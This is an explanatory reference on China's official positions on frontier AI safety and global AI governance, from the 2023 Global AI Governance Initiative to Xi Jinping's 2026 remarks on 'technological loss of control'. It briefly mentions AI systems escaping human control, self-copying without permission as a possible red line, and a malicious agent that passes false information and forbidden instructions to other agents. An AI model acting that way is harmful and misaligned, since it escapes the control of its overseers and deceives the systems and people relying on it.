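# The Chinese Government's Official Positions on Frontier AI Safety and Global AI Governance

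## Who speaks for China on AI, and what makes a statement binding

Chinese companies build the strongest AI models outside the United States, and the Chinese government wants a leading role in writing global rules for them. Since 2023, Chinese leaders, ministries and standards bodies have issued many texts on the dangers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and on how countries should govern it together. Some of these texts are rules that Chinese companies must obey. Others are speeches, technical guidance or proposals to foreign governments, which are not legally binding. To tell them apart, readers need to know which Chinese bodies issue which kinds of text.

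### The Party, the state and other voices

The Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese state are formally separate hierarchies, but the Party leads the state in both law and practice. Two laws passed by the National People's Congress establish this leadership. Article 3 of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) applies it to all lawmaking, and Article 5 of the *Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023) applies it to diplomacy. Party commissions sit above the ministries and Party committees sit inside them, as the Carnegie Endowment researcher Matt Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026). Top leaders set the direction and give approval, while ministries and agencies write almost all the AI rules. Sheehan warns that outsiders see little of the internal politics, and that parts of any such account are informed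 speculation.

A speech by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and the country's president, creates no legal duty for any company, but officials everywhere learn from it what belongs in their next plans and rules. For years Xi's fullest remarks on AI came in Politburo study sessions, where the Party's top leaders hear an expert briefing and Xi then speaks. The public gets only a summary, usually from Xinhua, the state news agency, as it did after the session of 30 January 2026 on future industries. According to *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021), a background brief from the National University of Singapore, Xi uses these sessions more to signal policy than to learn.

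*Reading the July Politburo Meeting* (Wang, 2026) explains how to interpret summaries of the Politburo's regular meetings, and most of its advice also applies to summaries of study sessions. Phrases such as "the meeting emphasized" usually reflect the remarks of the highest-ranking person present. The text is authoritative but compressed, and outsiders don't know how much the editors left out. Wang compares each new summary with an earlier one, looking for changed verbs and missing phrases, but grants that a missing phrase may only be an editor's cut. A public speech is therefore better evidence. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies makes this point in DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026) about Xi's July 2026 address in Shanghai, where he spoke directly to the country and the world.

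The State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties and issues major development plans, such as the 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad and carries out a strategy drawn up by a Communist Party foreign affairs body. Within the ministry, the Department of Arms Control coordinates AI policy, and its head holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The ministry uses statements to tell other governments China's position, but these do not bind Chinese developers.

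The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and generative AI, is the office that matters to developers. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) describes it as one institution with two nameplates, since it is both a state regulator and the office of a Party commission on cyberspace. Xi used to chair that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now. The CAC grew out of the Party's propaganda system, and Sheehan notes that its AI work focused on political content for most of the past five years. Over the last two years or so, it has also covered cyberattacks, psychological harm and AI agents.

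The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, has a less visible role. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. There was no public announcement, and how the coordination works is unclear, but since mid-2023 the NDRC has been listed second, after the CAC, among the agencies signing key AI regulations.

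TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards work, reports in *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) that the committee had published more than 400 national standards by April 2026. That spring TC260 set up a working group on AI with 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Siemens. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, also directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. A standard from the working group might become a government position, but an interview with Zhou about the laboratory's research would not be one.

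Statements from state media and scholars call for the same caution. Xinhua's summary of a Politburo session is an official text, but a commentary in a state newspaper is not, even if it repeats policy word for word. A typical example is *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), a Global Times article praising China's record. Scholars sometimes publish whole draft laws. One from the China University of Political Science and Law includes stricter governance of advanced systems, but it has no legal effect, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Even a serving minister's statement may create no obligations. In September 2026, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin called for a system to control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026), but his call did not itself change any company's duties.

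### The order of legal force

| Instrument | Who issues it | What force it has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Only the Constitution ranks higher |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding; yields to laws |
| Ministry rule | Ministries, the CAC, the NDRC | Binding; needs a basis higher up to add new duties |
| Mandatory national standard | State Council, or a body it authorises | Binding; nobody may sell a product that fails it |
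| Recommended standard | The State Council's standards authority | Voluntary, with one exception below |
| Framework | TC260 and similar bodies | Guidance |
| Diplomatic initiative | Top leaders or the Foreign Ministry | A proposal to other states |

Most of China's binding AI rules so far are ministry rules. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry rule may not add to anyone's obligations or reduce anyone's rights without a basis in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. A CAC rule that capped the size of training runs would therefore need such a basis. Where a subject falls under the authority of several ministries, Article 92 requires either a State Council regulation or a joint rule, which helps explain why several ministries tend to sign AI rules. The State Council can also change or annul any ministry rule it finds inappropriate.

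Ministries also issue "opinions" and "notices", which look official but typically cannot be enforced by courts. The CAC, the NDRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued opinions on AI agents in May 2026, as Trivium China reported in *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026). These opinions show where rules may come next.

Standards get their force from a different statute, the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Under Article 2, companies must implement mandatory standards, while the state "encourages" them to adopt recommended ones. Breaking a mandatory standard can bring civil liability, a mark on the company's credit record and, in serious cases, prosecution. The exception in the table comes from Articles 27 and 36, under which a company that publicly declares it follows a recommended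 standard must comply with it. Mandatory standards for AI are only now arriving. SESEC lists two in preparation in 2026, one for chatbots that imitate human companions and one for AI agents. Some of the people involved object that binding rules for agents are premature because the definition of an agent is unsettled.

A framework such as TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding, but in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) expect it to lead to standards and possibly regulations.

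China's diplomatic initiatives are less binding than its treaties. The Law on Foreign Relations commits China to promoting three of Xi's global initiatives, but it doesn't make any of them an obligation that another state could invoke. The State Council concludes treaties, and the legislature ratifies the important ones. Officials must first report any treaty that touches vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee. Article 30 of the law obliges the state to carry out its treaties in good faith, but under Article 31 doing so must not undermine sovereignty, national security or public interests. A treaty that let foreigners inspect Chinese data centres would conflict with Article 31, though the leadership could presumably decide that it served national security.

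Despite the formal order of legal force, regulators have sometimes acted before a rule was in place. In July 2021 the CAC opened a security review of the ride-hailing company DiDi two days after its $4.4 billion share sale in New York, though no law required approval for the sale. Eight days later the CAC published a draft rule that would require such reviews. It eventually fined DiDi $1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. A Chinese AI company would therefore be unwise to ignore a CAC "opinion", even where the statute makes compliance optional.

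### Two words that translators have to choose

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" (preventing accidents) and "security" (preventing attacks and threats to the state). Chinese officials use it for both, which Sheehan and Singer note blurs extreme AI risks together with cybersecurity and the censorship of sensitive topics. SESEC translates the name of TC260's new working group as "AI Security", while Sheehan translates it as "AI Safety/Security".

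"Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) is harder still. Arcesati lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among its meanings, besides the one an English reader would assume, that humans stay in control of AI. The term is very common and often appears beside *anquan*. For example, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* uses the phrase "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" in translating the official announcement of TC260's second framework.

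The invented sentence 企业必须确保人工智能安全可控, "companies must ensure that AI is *anquan* and *kekong*", has three defensible readings when it stands alone. One translator could write "Companies must ensure that AI is safe and stays under human control", which would encourage a reader worried about runaway systems. Another could write "Companies must ensure that AI is secure and free of foreign dependence", which is industrial policy. A third, knowing the CAC's history, might take it as an order to keep chatbots away from forbidden political topics. Readers can usually tell which is meant from the surrounding text and from whether it also uses *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", the more specific term for AI acting outside human control, which Xi has now used in public.

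### Where Chinese models stand

Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, and the developer cannot recall them. A Mozilla report of September 2026 put the lag at about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one widely watched text ranking in July. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). State media favour a smaller figure, "around 3 percent" in China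 Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures come from different measures and cannot be converted into one another.

The gap between Chinese and American models affects how much Beijing would lose from a limit on AI, as does the kind of limit. A worldwide freeze on more capable models would lock in an American lead that Chinese companies expect to close. A ban on releasing weights would mainly hurt China, whose companies lead in open models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and a ban would end that chance. But being close to the frontier also gives Beijing reasons to talk about safety. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group argues that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of the underlying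 models as a distant problem while those models lagged, and that they take it up more readily now that credible global leadership seems to require it.

### Binding limits and the five levels of commitment

A binding limit is a rule with legal force that forbids or caps some AI development or use. A legal duty to register a model counts as one only if the regulator can refuse the registration. A leader's pledge never to build some kind of system remains a principle unless it has legal force.

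Official texts can range from a passing expression of concern to a treaty with inspections. The scale below sorts them by how far the Chinese state has bound itself or its companies. The scale is this reference's own, and Chinese officials do not use it. Every example is invented.

1. Naming a risk: "Advanced AI may escape human control."
2. Stating a principle: "Humans should always keep control of AI."
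3. Binding domestic developers: "No company may release a model that fails the state's loss-of-control test."
4. Binding the Chinese state towards other states: "Each party shall prohibit training runs above the agreed size on its territory."
5. Accepting outside verification: "Each party shall admit the other's inspectors to its data centres."

A government does not have to reach these levels in order. It could bind its own companies tightly without ever signing an international agreement. Such a domestic rule is binding while it is in force, but the body that issued it can repeal it without asking any other country. Mandatory standards can reach the third level, while recommended ones ordinarily stay at the second. A joint statement by two presidents also ordinarily stays at the second level, unless the two governments give it the legal force of an agreement.

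## The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and the Action Plan of 2025

Two documents contain most of what China has proposed to other countries about AI. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, and Premier Li Qiang announced the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025. The Initiative is a statement of principles in eleven paragraphs, while the Action Plan has thirteen points and is closer to a work programme. Both are non-binding proposals, but their wording deserves close reading because Chinese officials reuse such phrases for years.

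### The Initiative of October 2023

Xi spoke at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting for countries that take part in China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad. A day earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on the export of advanced AI chips. After the first controls, in October 2022, American companies had kept selling China slightly weaker chips that fell just outside the limits. The new rules covered those chips too, and extended the licensing requirement to more than 40 other countries to stop chips from reaching China through them.

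One paragraph of the Initiative appears to respond to American chip controls. In the official English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to keep other countries from developing AI. It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for American sanctions and export controls. The paragraph names no country. Because such a text takes time to draft and clear, the paragraph is very unlikely to be a response to that week's rules in particular, but a year of chip controls had already given the drafters reason to write it.

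In the same paragraph, China says that every country, whatever its size or political system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. This is the sentence that matters most for any future limit on AI. A treaty that let two or three powers train the most capable models and barred all others from doing so would violate this principle. A freeze that kept every country at its current level, with American labs ahead, arguably would too. A uniform ceiling would fit better, because countries below it could keep catching up. China also calls in this paragraph for AI technology to be available to the public on open-source terms, which is hard to reconcile with any rule against releasing the weights of dangerous models.

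Only one of the eleven paragraphs is mainly about the safety of AI systems themselves. In it, China proposes a system of testing and assessment "based on AI risk levels", with management by tier and category, which in ordinary regulatory practice means stricter rules for riskier systems. It also calls for "agile governance", meaning that regulators should be able to change the rules quickly as the technology changes. Developers should make AI easier to explain and predict, and should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", a much plainer phrase than "controllable". The paragraph does not define the risk levels or specify who would run the tests, what would happen to a system that failed, or how a developer could demonstrate control, so it counts as a principle on the five-level scale.

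The remaining paragraphs call for companies that sell AI abroad to obey local law, and oppose using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. They urge governments to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent about military AI. Other paragraphs cover privacy, bias and ethical review. For governance between states, China favours consensus, "a gradual approach" and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Under consensus, a single objector can hold up a rule. The final paragraph supports "discussions" in the UN on an international institution to govern AI, but does not propose one or specify its powers.

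*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published on the day of the speech, lists the Initiative's "core components". These include opposition to exclusive groups, testing by risk level, the UN institution and help for developing countries. The list does not include human control, apart from the word "controllable". The remarks also present the Initiative as a way of advancing Xi's three earlier global initiatives, on development, security and civilisation, all three of which the Law on Foreign Relations commits China to promoting.

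Five days after the speech, China's ambassador to the UN asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text as a General Assembly document, and it appeared as A/78/565 on 30 October. *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023) lists it under five agenda items. Four concern digital technology, science, information security and cybercrime. The fifth, surprisingly, is the Biological Weapons Convention, although the Initiative has no clause on biological weapons and the letter gives no reason for the choice. Any member state can have a document circulated this way without a vote, so the UN number is not evidence that other countries agreed with the contents.

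Chinese official documents have continued to refer to the Initiative. TC260 presented its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 as a way of carrying it out. In November 2025, four months after the Action Plan came out, China's written contribution to a UN panel on science and technology for development opened with the Initiative's text (China, 2025).

### The thirteen points of the Action Plan

Li presented the Action Plan at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. There he also proposed what became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that its member states founded by agreement on 16 July 2026. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the conference and its high-level meeting on AI governance as the publisher. A commentary in China Daily (2025)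 attributed the plan jointly to China and "global partners". However, the text has no signatories, and China's ambassador sent it to the UN.

The 2025 Action Plan sets out six principles: AI for good, national sovereignty, development goals, safety and controllability, fairness, and open cooperation. A China Daily commentator considered development the central principle and saw the plan's main contribution as treating AI as a strategic resource for global development. Only one of the plan's thirteen points is mainly about safety, which supports this reading.

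The first four points of the 2025 Action Plan are about building and using AI. The plan encourages "bold experimentation and exploration" and the removal of technology barriers. It calls for AI in factories, hospitals, schools and farms. It also calls for more clean power, networks, computing capacity and data centres, common standards for computing power, and help for the Global South in using all of these. Under point 9, governments would lead by adopting reliable AI in public services, and the safety of those systems would be regularly assessed.

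Point 6 supports the free movement of data alongside privacy protection and suggests a global platform for sharing data. Point 7, on energy, proposes joint standards for the electricity and water that AI consumes and supports low-power chips. Point 8 assigns the work on technical standards to the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and stresses the role of industry in speeding it up.

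The Action Plan devotes its long fifth point to open source. It calls for cross-border open-source communities and shared technical documentation, so that poorer countries can build on existing work. It also adds two qualifications that the Initiative lacked, calling for "technical safety guidelines for open-source communities" and limiting the open flow to "non-sensitive technology resources". Because the plan doesn't require anyone to define "sensitive" in advance, a government could later restrict its strongest open-weight models without contradicting it.

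Point 10 of the Action Plan, on safety, calls for "timely risk assessment" leading to a "widely recognized safety governance framework", tiered management, "a risk testing and evaluation system for AI", and information sharing and emergency responses for "AI safety risks and threats". It also calls for better protection of training data, more money for research, secure development standards and ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse. Some of these proposals could be substantive. For instance, if two countries shared information about threats, one could warn the other that a model had helped someone attack a power grid. Such a system would need contact points, a definition of a reportable incident and some protection for secrets, and the plan provides none of them.

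The last three points are institutional. Point 11 makes the UN the "main channel" and supports two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Point 12 is about capacity building. Alongside laboratories and training programmes, it proposes platforms on which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments, so that a model tested in one country would not need a second test in another. This could raise standards everywhere, or it could let the country with the most lenient tests set them. Point 13 encourages companies and think tanks from different countries to talk to one another.

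China also sent the Action Plan to the UN. In his covering letter, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, Fu (2025) described the plan as further follow-up to the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024. He filed it only under the agenda item on following up UN conferences in the economic and social fields, whereas China had also submitted the Initiative to the General Assembly under security items. This procedural difference fits a text that is mostly about development.

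### The American plan of the same week

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, three days before Li's speech. The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) interprets the Chinese plan as a sign of China's ambition to shape global AI governance as technological competition intensifies.

The two plans overlap on practical matters but differ on international policy. Both governments wanted more data centres and electricity, faster adoption, more open models, and more research on interpretability, the study of why an AI system produces the outputs it does. Internationally, the White House wanted to export complete packages of American AI to allies, tighten the enforcement of chip controls and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. China offered developing countries a share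 in the technology and wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance.

The American plan is more specific about safety than the Chinese one and usually names an agency for each task. The Department of Homeland Security would lead a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, and a unit of the Commerce Department would evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. The comparison is a little unfair to China, because a president can instruct American agencies while a Chinese premier cannot instruct foreign ones. Neither plan limits how capable a model may become.

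### The safety clauses side by side

| Subject | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human control | Developers should keep AI "always" under human control | "Safety and controllability" as a general principle | Developers' responsibility gone |
| Testing | Testing and assessment by risk level | Risk testing and evaluation, tiered management | Little; levels undefined in both |
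| Threats and emergencies | General exchange of information on governance | Information sharing and emergency response for AI safety threats | New |
| Understanding systems | Explainability, predictability | Interpretability, transparency, research money, secure development standards | More specific; predictability gone |
| Tracing | AI that people can review, monitor and trace | Traceability for AI services | Narrower |
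| Misuse | Terrorists, extremists, organised crime; prudence in military use | Misuse and abuse in general | Named actors and military use gone |
| Open source | Sharing on open-source terms | Sharing, with safety guidelines | New caution |

The 2025 Action Plan is better than the 2023 Initiative on what governments might do together when something goes wrong, but worse on who is responsible for keeping AI under control. The Initiative makes developers responsible for keeping AI under human control. The Action Plan does not assign this responsibility to developers, and it replaces "human control" with the more ambiguous "controllability". China was still submitting the Initiative to the UN four months after the Action Plan, so the 2023 sentence remained part of its official position, and it would be rash to call the change a retreat. The military clause may have been dropped simply because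 states discuss military AI in other forums.

Neither text sets a threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a dangerous capability, above which stricter rules would begin. The Action Plan uses the word "thresholds" once, in its point on open source, to mean barriers to entry, which it aims to lower. Neither text contains a prohibition. The closest equivalent is the Initiative's list of practices that China "opposes", such as spreading disinformation and stealing personal data, none of which concerns what a model can do.

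On who must act, the Initiative mentions "R&D entities" and "major countries". The Action Plan gives public bodies a role in using AI and encourages "leading countries in AI" to help poorer ones. All six sentences of its safety clause begin with "We need to", and two of them continue with "explore". The plan has no signatories, so it is hard to know who "we" are.

### Capacity building: the part that moved

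The most visible follow-up between the two texts concerned help for developing countries. On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, by consensus, a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it. The United States also supported it, a few months after China had backed an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. The Chinese resolution covers only civilian AI. In it, the Assembly encourages richer countries to help poorer ones with training, infrastructure and technology, and calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. The call for a fair environment is a milder form of the Initiative's complaint about barriers, and the United States was willing to accept it. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so this one does not oblige any country to provide funding.

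Foreign Minister Wang Yi followed in September 2024 with China's own plan, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Most of its aims concern infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, skills and data. Another is to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. The plan also promises ten training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. Neither the Initiative nor the 2025 Action Plan contains a promise with a number and a date. The commitment is modest, but outsiders can check whether China kept it, which they cannot do with "tiered management".

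A review of the Action Plan's first year, published by Fudan University in Shanghai in July 2026, suggests that some Chinese scholars find courses insufficient. According to the review, cooperation should go beyond buying equipment, connecting to platforms and short-term training, and build up local computing power, data governance, models for languages with little training data, and tools for safety assessment. The goal should be independent capacity, without new technological dependence. As already noted, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees China's popular open models as a chance to create that dependence. Both could be right, since a government can promise independence and still welcome the dependence that comes with supplying cheap, good models. One sign of which prevails would be whether recipient countries can run, modify and test the systems without Chinese help.

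### The texts of July 2026

On 17 July 2026, in the week of WAICO's founding, Chinese agencies released three further texts at that year's conference. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) lists two of them among the "key outcome documents" in its account of a meeting with representatives from 102 countries and international organisations. Despite this label, the participants did not negotiate the two texts. The NDRC and other Chinese departments issued one, and the other was released under the guidance of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and "relevant parties".

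The NDRC's AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan consists of eight short actions, on data, computing power, open source, industrial use, talent, standards, safety and ethics. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably" WAICO's to-do list, though the plan never names the organisation. The safety clause is in the seventh action of the full Chinese text, published in the Beijing News (新京报) report *《人工智能合作发展行动计划》公布* (2026). The clause resembles point 10 of the 2025 plan and reuses several of its phrases, including those on explainability, transparency, misuse and platforms for best practice, but it omits risk assessment, risk testing and tiered management.

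The wording on threats also changed. The 2025 text called for countries to share information on "AI safety risks and threats". The 2026 text refers instead to *wangluo anquan* threats, a term that clearly means cybersecurity, whereas *anquan* alone is ambiguous. The new phrase would not cover an AI system that escaped its developer's control without attacking anyone's network. But the narrower wording may be easier to put into practice, because governments already have channels for exchanging warnings about cyberattacks. It also suited the summer of 2026, when, as DigiChina notes, Washington and Beijing were taking tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at each other's frontier models.

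Even Xinhua, China's state news agency, translated the seventh action as a whole in two ways. *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) describes it as cooperation on "AI security and governance", while *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) describes it as cooperation on "AI safety governance". An English reader could easily take the first to be about hacking and the second to be about AI systems escaping human control.

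The second text, the action plan on international AI ethics governance, retains tiered risk control. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the plan calls on countries to manage risks by category and tier, and to govern the ethics of AI over its whole life cycle, "in light of their national conditions". This wording leaves each government to decide what its tiers are and what follows from them. The industry ministry will seek partners among international organisations, promote the open-source release of tools for explainability, privacy protection and reducing bias, and bring the ethics of science and technology into Chinese schools and universities. Xinhua's summary does not mention loss of control.

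The third text, proposed by the CAC, is the Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents. It covers AI agents, software that carries out tasks and makes decisions with little direct supervision. The initiative grew out of domestic work on agents, including the May opinions, which the CAC had explained to reporters in its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The phrase "standardized application and innovative development" also appears in the fourth action of the NDRC's international plan.

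The CAC's initiative focuses on interoperability. AI agents from different companies and countries often cannot identify or understand one another, so the CAC proposes common identity markers, interfaces and protocols, with international standards open to all. It also calls for funding, tools and training for developing countries. *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026), published by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, notes that the proposal is not a binding agreement.

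The sixth of the initiative's ten items covers safety in a single long sentence, according to the full text in *《智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议》发布* (2026), published by the business outlet Yicai (第一财经). Under this item, countries should build a safety framework for the whole life of an agent, consider safety and ethics during development, take the effects of agents on cybersecurity seriously, and release and use agents responsibly. Cooperation between agents must never cross the "safety bottom line" or the "red line of human dignity". In international debates on AI, a red line usually means something specific that no system may do, such as copying itself without permission. The CAC did not define either of its lines, so nobody could tell whether a given agent had crossed one.

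In the first item, the CAC urges research to move multi-agent systems from "controllable interaction" towards "autonomous coordination". This is probably an engineering goal, in which agents would divide work among themselves instead of following a script. But "controllable" (*kekong*), the word China uses elsewhere to promise human control, here describes a stage to move beyond, and no item in the text requires that a person be able to interrupt the agents once they coordinate on their own.

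State television made the initiative sound stricter than its published text. CCTV News' *视频丨未来全球智能体如何建设良好生态* (2026) credited it with principles of trusted identity, traceable behaviour and assignable responsibility. The text covers identity markers but has no clause on tracing an agent's actions or on who is responsible for damage. In the same report, Ou Zhonghong, a computer scientist at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, explained why such clauses might be needed: a malicious agent that joined a network could pass false information and forbidden instructions to the others, and so reach factories, hospitals and banks.

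All three texts are aimed mainly at the developing world. Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, points to the NDRC's offer of public scientific goods for the Global South and to the CAC's item on respecting "diverse governance models". American officials may dismiss such lines, she writes, but they are not the intended readers, and the offer probably matters more in countries without frontier labs, which is most countries. She also doubts that Beijing would put these promises ahead of its own political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data and in traditional characters to depend less on Chinese models. It is hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project in the name of cultural diversity.

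## Xi Jinping and the Politburo on AI risk

Chinese officials write their international initiatives with foreign governments in mind. Xi Jinping's speeches to his own ministers and provincial leaders may better show what worries him, but they are harder to obtain. Xinhua publishes a summary first, and the speech itself may appear months later in *Qiushi* (求是), the Party's main theory journal. Official editors decide what goes into both versions.

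### Self-reliance first, risk near the end

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018, more than a year after the government adopted a national AI plan with targets up to 2030. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), a translation of Xinhua's summary, contains two sentences on risk. Xi wanted AI to be "secure, reliable, and controllable", where "secure" translates *anquan*.

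In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee devoted to reform, adopted a resolution that addressed AI safety. DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, by Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, quotes its call for China to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety". The clause went further than a warning because it was an instruction to build something, but it contains no agency, deadline or description of the danger.

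On 25 April 2025 the Politburo returned to AI in a study session, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the industry with its models. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, set up an institute for AI and robotics in 1986 and later started a contest for self-driving cars, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thought the choice of lecturer was significant because Zheng works on computer vision, not the kind of AI that was then booming. Toner also noted that the summary of the session does not mention language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The Politburo did not seem especially interested in these developments, or at least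 did not want to emphasise them to an outside audience.

Most of Xinhua's summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025, translated by CSET), is about how China can "win superiority" in AI. Xi called for more basic research, and for finance, government purchasing and schools to support the effort. He wanted China's AI chips and basic software to be *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "autonomously controllable", which DigiChina's editors explain as independent of problematic foreign suppliers. Three paragraphs later he called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, but there *kekong* refers to how the technology behaves.

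In the next passage, which safety researchers abroad picked up, Xi said AI brings unprecedented opportunities and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". He said China should speed up its laws, policies, application rules and ethical standards, and build systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies.

Analysts disagreed about its significance. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow soon. He also thought Xi's description of AI as a "public good" echoed a statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Venice in 2024. The phrase is weak evidence of a connection, because Xi promised in 2020 to make a Chinese Covid vaccine a "global public good" and the term is common in Chinese diplomacy.

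Wagner and Zhou were more cautious. They believed the leadership had not called AI risks unprecedented before, and they thought it unusual for such a high-level document to include a whole paragraph on safety. But Xi did not describe a scenario or a particular kind of system, and ethics guidelines from 2021 and a national emergency plan revised in February 2025 already referred to similar monitoring and emergency mechanisms. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that frontier risks were discussed at the session.

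Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, concluded from the April session that policymakers seem tacitly in favour of AGI, provided that it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. Westerners sometimes assume instead that the Party would never permit AGI because it could not control it. Her reading would fit the argument in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) that the balance between control and growth has shifted in cycles since 2017, depending on how strong the leaders think China's technology and economy are.

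A November 2025 Politburo session on policing the internet is some evidence against another common assumption, that the Party chiefly fears AI as a threat to censorship. Xi still worried about what people say online, but CSET concludes in its introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party Central* (2025) that he saw AI more as an enabler of control than as a threat to it.

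### What the January 2026 summary left out

On 20 January 2026 Xi spoke to ministers and provincial leaders at the Central Party School, where the Party trains senior officials. He called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which drew on the South China Morning Post. According to Trivium China, Xinhua disclosed four days later that the balance between developing AI and containing its security risks had featured prominently in the speech.

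Yet the text that *Qiushi* published on 30 April has only one sentence on AI, which it gives as an example of how China's circumstances are changing, just before the shrinking population. Xi says AI has brought progress and also "some potential hidden dangers" (一些潜在隐患), which he does not list, and the word "epoch-making" does not appear. Either editors trimmed the speech, or Xi made the stronger remarks at another point in the meeting.

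Ten days later, the Politburo held a study session on future industries. The lecturer was Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) is a translation of Xinhua's summary by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. In it, Xi asks officials to balance development and security and to "guard against related risks". The summary contains nothing more about risks.

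*Qiushi* published the full speech about four months later, and the Chinese text is much more specific than the earlier summary. Xi called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, the same three as in April 2025. He also told officials to prepare in advance for new types of risk such as "technological loss of control, ethical lapses and data misuse" (技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用). The summary had not mentioned loss of control.

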